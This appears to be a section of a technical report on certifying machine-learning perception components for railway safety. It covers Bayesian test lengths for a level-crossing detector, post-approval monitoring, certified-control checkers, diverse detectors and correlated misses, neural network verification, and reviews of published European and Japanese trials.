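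Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as being 90 per cent sure that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000. Infinitely many complete priors fit this belief. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test, so the assessor need not choose among them.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst case has only two possible miss rates. If the illustrative test has no misses, the calculation assigns 90 per cent of the probability to a network that misses exactly one object in 10,000, and 10 per cent to a network just above the limit of one in 1,000. The test would be more likely to expose a much worse network, so assuming one would make the test look more informative.

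The calculation then has the same form as the one for an improved version in the previous section. With these figures, 830 detections without a miss leave a weight of 0.828 for the good network and 0.044 for the bad one. The belief that the network is good is therefore 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or about 95 per cent.

The table shows how the number of demands depends on the starting belief. The last column assumes 100 of the illustrative crossings, which together produce five demands a day.

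| Prior belief in a rate of at most one in 10,000 | Demands without a miss for 95 per cent belief in the limit of one in 1,000 | Time at 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | about 830 | 5.5 months |
| 72 per cent | about 2,220 | 15 months |
| 50 per cent | about 3,270 | 21 months |
| 10 per cent | about 5,710 | 3.1 years |

The classical test needs 2,995 demands, so in this example the method shortens the test only if the prior belief is above about 56 per cent. However, "confidence" means something different in the classical test than in this method.

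No amount of failure-free testing would justify claiming a failure rate below one in 10,000 from this prior, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower rate. An assessor who was already 95 per cent confident in the claim would need no test. The prior therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test results.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to fatal accidents involving self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

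Zhao and colleagues suppose that the developer aims for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with a 90 per cent prior belief that the developer has succeeded, and rises to 476 million with a 10 per cent prior belief. The lower figure is a quarter of the RAND study's, but it applies only to someone who has good reason to be 90 per cent sure of success before the road tests begin.

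A single failure considerably increases the mileage required. For a target of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, a Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles if there is one fatality. The conservative method with 90 per cent prior belief requires 3.88 billion miles.

The crossing example behaves similarly. After a miss, the calculation also needs a lower bound, the best miss rate the assessor thinks achievable. With a lower bound of one in a million and one miss, the assessor would need about 7,660 demands to reach 95 per cent belief, compared with 830 without a miss. The classical test that allows one failure needs only 4,740. In the worst case, the prior belief refers to a nearly perfect network, which would hardly ever miss an object, so a miss is strong evidence against that belief.

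### Justifying the prior belief

According to Zhao and colleagues, prior confidence might come from simulation, from experience with similar development practices in similar projects, or from verifying a separate safety subsystem. Such a subsystem, for example one that only has to bring a vehicle to a safe stop, can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues consider how to support strong enough beliefs for self-driving cars an unsolved problem.

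Few suppliers could cite their earlier networks as evidence for a new one, because few could prove that even one of those networks was a success. Success here means missing at most one object in 10,000, and showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 demands without a miss for each network. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini give for a development method with a perfect record, a supplier would need eight successes in eight projects to justify 90 per cent belief in success on the ninth.

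Validation pictures are another possible source of evidence, though the main doubt is whether they represent the crossings in service. If the assessor starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely, about 23,000 independent detections without a miss give a 90 per cent probability that the rate is at most one in 10,000. If the pictures were fully representative, they would already support the limit of one in 1,000, and further testing would add little to the statistical case.

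Suppose the assessor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the validation results apply to the new crossings, and gives the network no credit if they do not. The prior belief is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, and the test needs about 2,220 demands instead of 830. The assessor could treat the service record from another railway the same way, discounting it for differences between the lines and for unreported failures.

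If the argument relies on a separate safety subsystem, the prior belief applies to the network and subsystem together. For example, a reliable radar might justify 90 per cent belief that the radar and network together miss at most one object in 10,000. The 830 demands must then test both together, and the result would not support using the network alone if the radar broke down.

The assessor should record the prior and the reasons for it before seeing the test results, and must not use the same evidence twice. If the first 500 detections in the test period persuaded the assessor that the network was good, the assessor can include them in the prior or in the count, but not both.

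### Monitoring after approval

EPSF requires a monitoring process and wants applicants to address the expiry of the training, the point at which the training data no longer match what the component encounters. It leaves open whether anyone can continually monitor such changes.

Ordinary incident reporting would provide only part of this evidence. French rail operators must notify EPSF of safety events, and the database grows by more than 20,000 events a year. A missed object would normally enter such a database only if someone noticed it. The duty holder at the illustrative crossings would therefore have to keep collecting its own evidence.

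| What to count or measure | What it can reveal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects, from reference sensors and labelled samples | A change in the miss rate | Misses are rare, so a change takes a long time to show |
| False alarms | New shadows, dirt or unfamiliar objects | They may fall while missed objects increase |
| Scores for detected objects | A gradual loss of margin above the threshold | They exclude objects that the network missed |
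| Results with staged objects, repeated every few months | Ageing of a particular camera | Staff can stage only a few kinds of object |
| Brightness and contrast of the pictures | A dirty or scratched lens, a failing lamp | The effect on the miss rate is uncertain |
| Changes at the site | New lighting, buildings or road layouts | Someone has to report them |

Even if every miss were detected, counting misses alone would be a slow way to notice a rise in the miss rate. A network exactly at the limit would miss about nine objects a year across 500 crossings. If the duty holder investigated whenever the yearly count reached 16, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one year in 40. If the miss rate doubled, the chance of the count reaching 16 within a year would be only about 73 per cent. A severe fault at one crossing might hardly affect the total, so the duty holder should also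 compare individual crossings, using scores and staged objects.

As cameras age, earlier evidence gradually becomes less relevant. If the oldest camera in the tests was four years old, the record contains no demands that apply to the cameras in service once they reach five. The duty holder can replace cameras at four years, or keep a few older ones running silently at the crossings and test them before the rest reach the same age.

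A new type of signal affects a signal-reading component all at once. If one signal in 200 on a line changes to a design new to the component, a million correct readings of the old designs give no direct evidence about the new one. Under the cautious rule that Kläs and colleagues use for inputs outside the tested scope, every reading of the new signals would count as wrong, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure probability. The railway plans this change itself, unlike the ageing of a camera, so it can test the component on the new design before installing the new signals.

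Kläs and colleagues also treat the share of inputs outside the scope as growing over time. In their stop-sign example, the signs may get a new design, and new types of buildings and road users may appear. They estimate the growth from data on where vehicles have travelled and how often signs have changed, and from expert judgement, which should be suitably pessimistic.

A duty holder could use this approach to set a review date. Suppose the illustrative network has passed a test of about 6,000 demands, which supports a miss rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate of one in 1,000. Experts estimate that the share of demands involving new, untested conditions grows by 0.02 percentage points a year. If the network misses the object in every such demand, its total miss rate reaches the limit after about two and a half years. The review should take place before then, and new tests could restart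 this period. By comparison, Swiss type approvals are normally valid for ten years.

Some events should trigger a review before the scheduled date. Under EN 50129, the duty holder must assess the safety impact of every change request. If a modification could affect safety, the project repeats the relevant part of the safety life cycle and updates the safety case. This procedure covers a new camera or threshold, but it does not cover changes to the surroundings, such as a neighbour building a white wall behind the crossing, because nobody submits a change request for them. The monitoring plan should therefore list changes to the surroundings as reasons for a review, together with any confirmed missed object and any sustained fall in scores.

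The duty holder can sometimes keep the network in use at some crossings during a review. If the scores fall only for cameras over a certain age, signallers can take over at the crossings with those cameras while the network continues to operate at the others. If the cause is unknown, or could affect all sites, it is safer to return the decision to signallers everywhere until replay and staged tests have identified the fault.

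## Independent checks and analytical proof where testing falls short

At the higher SILs, no test period of practical length can show that a network meets its target on its own, but system design can reduce what the tests have to show. In their 2020 paper, Braband and Schäbe suggest pairing the network with a conventional system that is simple enough to reach the required SIL. The conventional system would check every dangerous decision with simpler algorithms and block the unsafe ones.

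### A controller that checks the network's result

CLEARSY, a company that develops and sells safety-critical railway systems, built a demonstration of this design under the direction of the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes how it calculates the length of free track ahead of a train:

1. A neural network takes a picture from one camera and marks the path of the track.
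2. A conventional controller takes a picture from a second camera and looks for the edges of the rails, but only along the lines that the network marked.
3. The controller checks that the lines could be a railway track. They must be parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes.
4. If the path passes, the controller uses the geometry of the camera to calculate how far it extends. Otherwise it reports a distance of zero.

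The safety argument depends only on the controller. The reported distance must never exceed the real one, and Henon divides this requirement into four: any path the controller accepts must be free track, the geometrical formulas must be right, the code must implement them correctly, and the computer must run the code correctly. If the network marks a hedge by mistake, the controller should find no rails there and report a distance of zero.

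Signalling suppliers have long experience of proving code and hardware. It is harder to prove that an accepted path is free track, because that depends on what can appear in front of a train. Henon argues that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. This is convincing for a car or a fallen tree, which would hide part of a rail. But a child crouching midway between the rails could leave both visible, and even a faultless controller would then accept the path.

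The demonstration gives little evidence about real railways. CLEARSY trained the network on 650 pictures from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Distances were imprecise because the cameras had no zoom. Henon calls the system a proof of concept, not a product. By contrast, CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) presents the design as a way to use AI in critical railway functions while meeting the highest safety standards. Neither account reports an independent assessment, so the best outside evidence comes from university tests of similar checkers.

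### University tests of similar checkers

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design for self-driving cars. It relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main program gives the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and the sensor readings that support it. The sensors digitally sign their readings, so the main program can choose which readings to include but cannot invent any.

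In the main example, the certificate is a set of LiDAR points showing that the road is clear. The checker confirms that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance and that the points cover the whole lane without large gaps. An obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps would block enough beams to make the certificate fail. The main program also removes reflections from snowflakes, a complicated task that the checker does not have to perform.

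Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker accepted a clear road through the confetti. When they changed the main program so that it wrongly removed the cables too, the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main program, and the team proved it correct by hand. It would still accept a road with a tall, very thin object on it, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock.

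In the KI-LOK project, Roßbach and Leuschel in Düsseldorf tested a railway version, described in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023). A network found shunting signals, which control low-speed movements in yards, and a checker then looked for two similar half-circles at the right angle. On 28,283 artificial pictures, the checker cut one network's false detections from 3,545 to 3, but it also cut correct detections from 26,790 to 22,831. The network had already missed more than a third of the 43,638 signals in the pictures, and the checker could not recover those.

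Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, connected this checker to a simulated train. They also added a rule that stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. With the map rule alone, 82.8 per cent of 500 runs were safe. Adding the checker removed every false detection, but only 63.0 per cent of runs were safe because the checker also rejected some correct detections, including stop signals, and the train could then pass a signal at "stop".

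A checker should therefore be able to block only outputs that let a train proceed. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4 per cent of runs were safe. This was still slightly worse than using the map rule alone, and far below what a railway would need.

### Which functions allow such a check

Henon says that the method works best for problems that are easier to verify than to solve. The output that lets a train proceed must also come with evidence that a simple program can examine. The table applies these two conditions to some functions for which developers have proposed learned components.

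| Function | Output that lets a train proceed | Possible check | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding free track | The track is free for a given distance | Visible rails, correct gauge, plausible curves | Objects that hide neither rail |
| Signal reading | The signal shows "proceed" | Shape and colour of the signal, position on a map | Signals missing from the map, or meant for another track |
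| Train location | The train is on a particular track | Agreement with the track map and the distance travelled | Parallel tracks with the same shape |
| Level crossing with a camera | The crossing is clear | No simple one | Any object the network misses |
| Level crossing with LiDAR | The crossing is clear | Beams reach the known road surface without large gaps | Objects smaller than the gaps |

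In the crossing example, "clear" means that no object is present, and a short list of features in a picture cannot prove that. A railway could paint a regular pattern on the road and check that all of it is visible, but snow or dirt would hide the pattern. The check is feasible with LiDAR because the shape of the road is known in advance. The LiDAR check would then do most of the detection, and the network would mainly reduce false alarms by distinguishing snowflakes from objects.

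With a good checker, the network's own miss rate no longer has to meet the TFFR, but the project still needs a test period. Testers should look for situations in which the checker accepts an unsafe result, because proving the code correct cannot rule these out. For CLEARSY's design, they could place dummies of different sizes between the rails. They should also measure how often the checker rejects good results and check whether vibration moves the cameras out of alignment.

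### Two different detectors at the level crossing

Where no simple check is possible, a railway can add a second detector of a different kind. Suppose the target for the illustrative crossing is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 4. At 0.05 demands per day, this allows about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ misses per obstruction. To qualify, a network working alone would need to detect about 625,000 obstructions in a row without a miss.

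Now add a radar that can also hold the train. A dangerous failure then requires both detectors to miss the same object. Its probability is

P(both miss) = p × q

where p is the network's miss rate and q is the share of those missed objects that the radar misses too. If the misses are independent, q is simply the radar's ordinary miss rate, here one in 100. The table shows how the test length depends on q.

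| Share of the network's misses that the radar also misses (q) | Permitted miss rate for the network | Clean events needed | Time at 500 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, or no radar | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 625,000 | 68 years |
| One in 10 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 62,500 | nearly 7 years |
| One in 100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,250 | about 8 months |

The project must also show that the radar misses no more than one object in 100, and can use the radar's service history to help show this if the history is good enough. Testing each detector at 97.5 per cent confidence keeps the combined confidence at 95 per cent or more. The network then needs about 7,700 clean events and the radar about 370.

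Even a weak dependence between the two detectors' misses can undo most of the benefit. In the middle row of the table, their correlation is only about 0.006, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, yet the test is ten times as long as it would be with independent misses.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured much stronger correlations between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Even when the networks in a pair had different training data, designs and starting values, their errors had a correlation of 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Giving the networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions lowered the correlation further, but not enough to obtain the full reduction in test data. A camera and a radar differ more than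 two views of a digit, so their misses may be less correlated.

Experience with conventional software also suggests caution. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports experiments in which using diverse systems reduced the probability of failure on demand by one or two orders of magnitude on average. The independent case at the crossing assumes a reduction of two orders, the top of that range.

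Dependence can arise even if neither detector affects the other. Suppose the radar misses a quarter of objects in wet snow and one in 200 at other times. If 2 per cent of demands occur in wet snow, its overall miss rate is about one in 100. But if 40 per cent of the network's misses also occur in wet snow, the radar misses

0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/200 ≈ 0.10

or one in ten of the objects that the network misses.

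### Measuring the dependence

To measure q, the project team must collect objects that the network missed and count how many of them the radar also missed. If the radar detects 29 such objects in a row, the team can be 95 per cent confident that q is at most one in ten. For a limit of one in 100, the radar must detect 299 in a row.

Ordinary closures supply these objects far too slowly. A network that misses 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ of objects would need about 600,000 demands to produce 29 misses, almost as many as a direct test of the network alone would require. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly.

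Staged tests are a practical alternative. Staff can recreate scenes that the network got wrong in validation, and look for new failures using dark clothing, fog or unusual postures. They then record whether the radar detects each object. The scenes should differ in more than small details.

The result still depends on the mix of scenes in which the network misses, and nobody knows what that mix is in normal operation. A cautious project would therefore use the highest q found in any condition. In the snow example this is one in four, which requires about 156,000 clean events. If signallers took over the crossings in wet snow, the highest remaining q would be one in 200, and about 3,100 clean events would be enough. Finding out when the detectors fail together can therefore reduce testing far more than a small improvement in either detector.

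*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* proposes a different test for a conventional image-processing program and a neural network that both look for obstacles from a train. For each picture, an algorithm identifies the pixels that determined each detector's output. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network. The paper treats bad weather separately, and at least one detector is expected to recognise it and stop the train.

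Passing this test would be useful evidence of diversity, but it would not establish a value of q. Two detectors may use different pixels and both still fail on a small, dark object. A statistical test can also miss a weak relationship, and at the crossing a correlation of 0.006 was enough to matter.

The paper's main result depends heavily on the detectors failing independently. It assumes that each detector misses 4 per cent of obstacles, so a pair misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. With an obstacle or degraded picture twice a day, three independent pairs give a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below the target of 10⁻⁷. If the second pair missed one in ten of the obstacles that the first pair missed, and the third missed one in ten of those missed by both, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 13 times the target. The paper notes that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection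 against random hardware faults, but not against faults from imperfect training.

### Deriving a failure rate from a model of the data

For higher SILs, Braband and Schäbe favour analytical proof. They point out that such proofs succeed for computer architectures and data transmission because engineers have a sensible model of how failures arise. For a learned component, engineers would need a model of at least part of the process that produces its data. They could then use that model to calculate a limit on the failure rate.

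Braband and Schäbe give the example of sorting objects into "left" and "right". The engineer estimates the mean and spread of each group's normal distribution from a sample. Because the estimates may be wrong, Braband and Schäbe replace each one with the least favourable value in its confidence range. They calculate the error probability from these values and add 2γ, where γ is the chance that a true value lies outside its range.

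For functions that act only on demand, IEC 61508 allows a failure probability of up to 0.1 at SIL 1 and 0.0001 at SIL 4. In their SIL 1 example, Braband and Schäbe assign half of the 0.1 to the hardware and half to the learned component.

The same method can reach SIL 4 with a fairly small sample. Suppose 10,000 "right" objects have an average measurement of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system classifies anything up to 1.8 as "left". With γ = 0.00001, the least favourable values are a mean of about 5.957 and a standard deviation of about 1.031. The calculation is then

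Φ((1.8 − 5.957) / 1.031) + 2γ ≈ 0.000028 + 0.00002 = 0.000048

This is just within 0.00005, half of the SIL 4 limit. A failure-free test would need about 60,000 events to support a limit of 0.00005 at 95 per cent confidence.

The reduction in testing depends on assuming a normal distribution, because the sample probably contains no objects near 1.8. Suppose one object in 5,000 belongs to an unusual group whose measurements centre on 1.8. The system would misclassify half of this group, adding 0.0001 to the error probability, which is twice the permitted share. A sample of 10,000 would contain only about two of these objects, and an engineer might dismiss them as outliers.

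This problem is harder for camera images. Nobody has a distribution for all the pictures of people, animals and vehicles that might appear on a crossing, and the rare ones matter most. Jackson and colleagues observe that developers use machine learning for perception because they cannot write a short rule linking pictures to correct answers. Modelling the network's scores instead would not solve this, because the model would have to extrapolate to scores that hardly appear in the sample.

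Braband and Schäbe accept that neural networks are a difficult case. They expect proofs to be easier for data with a physical structure, such as some sensor readings, and for more explainable methods, such as support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary that has provable properties. They add that a team that studies its data closely enough may find it easier to build a good statistical model than to train and test an AI system. For the crossing, this favours using radar or LiDAR for the part of the argument that needs a proof.

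In 2020, they set other researchers a deliberately small challenge. Points on a plane belong to two classes, and nothing is known about how the points arose. The task is to find what assumptions, if any, would allow a safety argument that meets an accepted standard. They warned that if no such argument is possible, at least some kinds of AI cannot be used for safety functions. Students have since worked on problems of this kind.

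### Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input within a defined range, so it doesn't require a distribution of inputs. A typical property to prove is that small changes to a particular image never change the network's answer. The software calculates the lowest and highest values each node can take, then uses these limits to calculate the range of possible outputs.

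In a small example of the method, an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One node outputs a = x, and another outputs b, which is x − 0.5 or zero, whichever is larger. The score is 2a − b, and the answer is "obstructed" if the score is above 0.75. Since a is at least 0.4 and b is at most 0.1, the score is at least 0.7, which is too low to prove that the answer is always "obstructed". The software then splits the range at 0.5. In the lower half, b is zero, so the score is at least 0.8. In the upper half, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.1, so the score is at least 0.9. Both minimums are above 0.75, so the answer is always "obstructed".

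Large networks may need a huge number of such splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between tools that prove properties like these or find counterexamples. Tools gain 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate limits quickly and combines this with repeated splitting. The 2026 problems included large image classifiers, but Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

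Networks that label every pixel, as CLEARSY's does, are harder to verify because they have so many outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that leading competitions included only simple networks of this type, with fewer than a million parameters. For large networks and high-resolution pictures, formal methods either take too long or give limits too loose to be useful. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) also reports that exact methods do not scale to such networks. It uses probabilistic guarantees instead, which again require representative samples.

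Another approach is to use a Lipschitz network, as described by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, in which the change in output is at most K times the change in input. If the network's score for a picture is m above the decision threshold, no change to the picture smaller than m/K can reverse the decision. This limit is quick to calculate, even for a picture that arrives during service.

The guarantee may not cover even a slight change in brightness. In the earlier example of a picture with a million pixels, removing a distant person changed the picture by a distance of about 2,450. A network that classifies both versions correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, so the guarantee for at least one of them can extend no further than about 1,225. Making every pixel about 1.2 units brighter, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, changes the picture by that much. A proof limited to changes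 in brightness could cover a wider range of them, but it would not cover rain or a dirty lens.

Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the network gives the same answer to similar pictures. If the network wrongly reports "clear" for the woman in the grey raincoat, the proof may confirm that it gives the same wrong answer for every slightly altered copy. People must still label each original picture correctly, and operational data are needed to determine how many pictures in service fall within the proven ranges.

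The proof must also hold for the computer installed at the crossing. Ladner and colleagues explain that many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. The competition therefore specified the software version for checking counterexamples. A railway would need a proof that allows for rounding on its own equipment, and would have to redo the proof after retraining the network.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using the guarantees during operation too. If the guaranteed range for a picture is too small, the system can switch to a slower method or hand the decision to a person. At the illustrative crossing, the control program could hold the train whenever a "clear" result had a small range. This would catch some borderline pictures, but not a picture where the network missed an object and the range was still large.

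## Published railway trials of machine-learning components

Railways in Europe and Japan have tried machine-learning components on working lines since the early 2020s, mainly to detect obstacles. None of the published trials was a safety qualification test in the sense of EN 50129. Most were demonstrations in which a driver or a conventional protection system stayed responsible for safety. But at some Japanese level crossings, a camera system can now warn approaching trains without anyone checking its output first.

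### German research on approval

TU Chemnitz's *KI-bezogene Test- und Zulassungsmethoden (SRCC-KI)* describes a project that ran from August 2020 to January 2022 and studied how a railway could get a machine-learning component approved. The team used two examples, obstacle detection and locating trains with fibre-optic cables. They found that none of the European standards for railway systems and software covered AI, and that nobody yet knew how to build the safety proof for a deep neural network. The one similar project they named, ATO-Risk, was due to finish at the end of 2023.

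The Chemnitz team also noted that the usual methods of proving safety hardly work for AI without operating experience. A railway cannot easily get that experience without approval. The team thought railways might be able to collect it under a rule similar to one in German road law, which allows driverless vehicles in defined areas if a human "technical supervisor" can switch the driving function off.

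Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe.trAIn* that the project of the same name, which ended in March 2025, produced a safety architecture, a virtual test field and two project standards. But they describe AI perception as lacking concrete standards and established development processes. Their summary mentions no trial on a railway, and the published KI-LOK tests used artificial pictures and a simulated train.

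### Obstacle detection that can brake a train

The most detailed account is *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026), which describes an empty passenger train that drove itself between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, and in the adjoining yards, from June to September 2025. The operator NS and the manufacturer CAF completed 49 automatic runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes.

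A stereo camera at the front of the train took ten pictures a second. A neural network marked people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles, and the system calculated the distance to each from the difference between the two lenses' views. A separate program with fixed rules then stopped the train if an object was on the track or within half a metre of it, and slowed the train if an object was up to 1.5 metres from the track. If the perception system failed, the train braked. A safety driver on board could take over at any time.

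For the main test, staff put a mannequin on a yard track at Enschede and let the train approach at 20 km/h in dry daylight. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacle in at least ten such runs. Ten detections in ten runs support a miss rate of no more than about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is generous, because the mannequin always wore an adult's reflective vest. With no dangerous failure in 9.75 hours, the upper limit on the dangerous failure rate is about 0.3 per hour, some 30,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

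The finding that no interventions were necessary also covers only the runs after the team had fixed problems with the collision avoidance system and its connection to the rest of the train. In earlier runs, safety drivers had to intervene because of these problems as the train approached obstacles. Braakman and colleagues do not give the number of these interventions. The network probably changed during the tests as well, since the team collected its 8,835 training pictures and 600 validation pictures from them step by step. In the validation pictures, the network missed some distant obstacles and some in crowds or groups of parked vehicles.

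The train's speed limited the trial more than the miss rate did. The stereo camera detected people consistently up to 50 metres away. The team estimated that the train needs 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h and 247 metres from 80 km/h. Braakman and colleagues give the top speed as 125 km/h in one place and 80 km/h in another, but at either speed even a perfect network using this camera would have detected a person far too late for the train to stop. Most of the 392 km therefore provides little evidence about collision avoidance. The team also had a LiDAR unit with a longer-range camera, which detected people up to 70 metres away when the train was stationary. They left this system out of the moving tests because it was less reliable.

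False alarms, for which there is no published count, mostly involved people standing behind the safety line on platforms and trains on neighbouring tracks where the line curved. All the runs took place in summer daylight, with occasional rain, and the team deliberately left out equipment faults and emergencies.

The signalling company AŽD (2025) reports that the EDITA railcar it built carried Czech passengers for more than 3,000 km between April and early October 2025, at up to 60 km/h. The train stopped for a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that had ignored the warning at a level crossing. AŽD does not say how the obstacle-detection software works or how many obstacles it missed. If it missed none, 3,000 km would support an upper limit of about one miss per 1,000 km.

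AŽD also states that the train stopped only for real obstacles, but this is evidently not a complete record of events. Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways* reports that the conventional train protection system halted the train on its first passenger journey. The driver on board, who still has to press a vigilance button, had forgotten to do so while talking to reporters.

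A more systematic programme on the same line was due to begin in early 2026. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki et al., 2026) describes how the team turned more than 20 operating situations into test scenarios, each with a required reaction and a way to check it. In one, the sensors detect an obstacle and the train must stop within the limits set by its protection system. This tests the sequence from detection to braking, but does not measure how often the sensors miss an obstacle.

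### Signal reading on a German branch line

Obstacle detectors miss few obstacles partly because they encounter few. A signal reader has to read a signal correctly every few minutes, so evidence of its reliability should accumulate faster.

Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann (2025) describe the ARTE project, in which Alstom, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Berlin automated a 20-year-old diesel train. On lines with the European train control system, a train can receive its permission to proceed by radio. The 36 km line between Northeim and Bodenfelde has ordinary lineside signals, so a camera system read them and passed the result to the automatic driving system. Bekehermes and colleagues do not say whether the camera system used machine learning, but the evidence would need the same treatment whether or not it did.

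The team tested the signal reader separately before using it to control the train. During the fully automatic runs in October and December 2024, the train approached signals about 110 times, and the system identified every one correctly. It also handled signals that changed to a less restrictive indication during the approach. At best, 110 correct readings support the claim that the error rate is below about 2.7 per cent.

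The true limit is probably weaker because the train ran back and forth on one line and passed the same signals repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that it approached each of 22 signals five times and that the correlation between readings of the same signal was 0.2. The 110 readings would then carry as much information as about 61 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about one in 20.

The published total also combines signals at "stop", where a misreading could be dangerous, with the rest. If only 20 of the 110 signals had been at "stop", the results could not show that the dangerous error rate was below about 14 per cent. If a train met one such signal an hour, reaching the SIL 1 band would require fewer than one dangerous misreading per 100,000 signals at "stop", and showing this would take about 300,000 correct readings of such signals. Future trials could easily report results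 separately for each signal indication.

An independent safety assessment of the runs was positive, and the railway's operations manager gave formal permission for the train to run among regular services. But the assessment relied on a safety driver who could take control at any moment, and the German train protection system stayed active in the background. The assessment is therefore evidence that the trial was safe, but it doesn't show that the signal reader was safe. Bekehermes and colleagues list the safety proof for the system among the next steps. Their team also changed equipment and settings during and between the tests, so the 110 readings may not all come from the same version of the system.

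ARTE tested obstacle detection only on Alstom's fenced track in Salzgitter, because safety rules do not allow dummies on a public line during operation. Any supplier that wants to stage many events will face the same restriction.

### Cameras at Japanese level crossings

According to Jiji Press's *Japanese Railway Firms Adopt AI Safety Systems at Crossings* (2026), Japan has about 200 level crossing accidents and 100 deaths a year, many involving older people who cannot get across in time. Conventional obstacle detectors mainly detect cars, so several railways have added cameras that detect people.

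Seibu Railway's *3D 画像解析踏切監視システム導入実証* describes an unusually thorough trial of such a system between 2018 and 2022. The system used a stereo camera to measure the height and size of objects, a method that ignores shadows and headlights. This was mostly conventional image analysis, and a component described as AI appeared only in the last stage. The trial is still useful here because its sequence is the one a learned component would need:

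| Stage | Days of data | What the system could do | Published errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic performance | 774 | Record only | 94 false alarms in 3,332 |
| 2. Comparison with a laser detector | 332 | Record only | 101 false alarms in 3,753; no misses |
| 3. Operation | 104 | Switch on warning signals for trains | No false alarms; three false reports of equipment faults |
| 4. AI train recognition | April to June 2022 | Cancel alarms caused by passing trains | One train not recognised |

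Many of the early false alarms had ordinary causes. Two programs' clocks disagreed, and heavy rain got inside a camera. The third stage had no false alarms in 104 days, which is encouraging but supports an upper limit of only about one every 35 days. Seibu reports the same alarm total for this stage as for the second, which was three times as long. That cannot be right, so the number of real detections is unknown.

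In the second stage, staff watched the video of every event that set off the laser but not the camera, and found none that required an alarm. If all 3,652 genuine alarms count as successful detections, the upper limit on the miss rate is about one in 1,220. That is the strongest figure from any of these trials, but it only accounts for misses that the laser detected. Such lasers scan a flat plane at a fixed height, so both systems could have missed a person lying on the ground without anyone noticing.

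All of these events also happened at one crossing. If results from the same crossing had a correlation of 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, any number of them would count as at most 20 independent events for predicting performance elsewhere. The limit for Seibu's other crossings, about 340 in all, would then be nearer one in seven.

In the fourth stage, the AI was meant to replace the track circuits that Seibu normally uses to stop a crossing detector from raising the alarm for the train itself. The AI would do this by recognising trains in the image. Its only error was failing to recognise an overexposed train, which caused a false alarm. Mistaking a lorry for a train would be more dangerous, because it would cancel a real alarm. Seibu does not say how often the trial tested for that.

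Other Japanese railways have since put machine-learning systems into regular use. Kintetsu Railway tested one at two crossings for about a year from April 2025. Jiji Press reports that the system has been in full operation at a crossing in Kyoto Prefecture since May 2026. If a person is still on the crossing when a train is due, the system triggers the crossing's emergency alarm, which alerts nearby trains. Since January 2025, Tobu Railway has had a system at four crossings that detects people by the outline of their skeleton and switches on warning signals for drivers, according to IoT Media's *東武鉄道、「踏切滞留AI検知システム」の導入で踏切事故削減へ*. Nagoya Railroad has AI detection at about 50 crossings.

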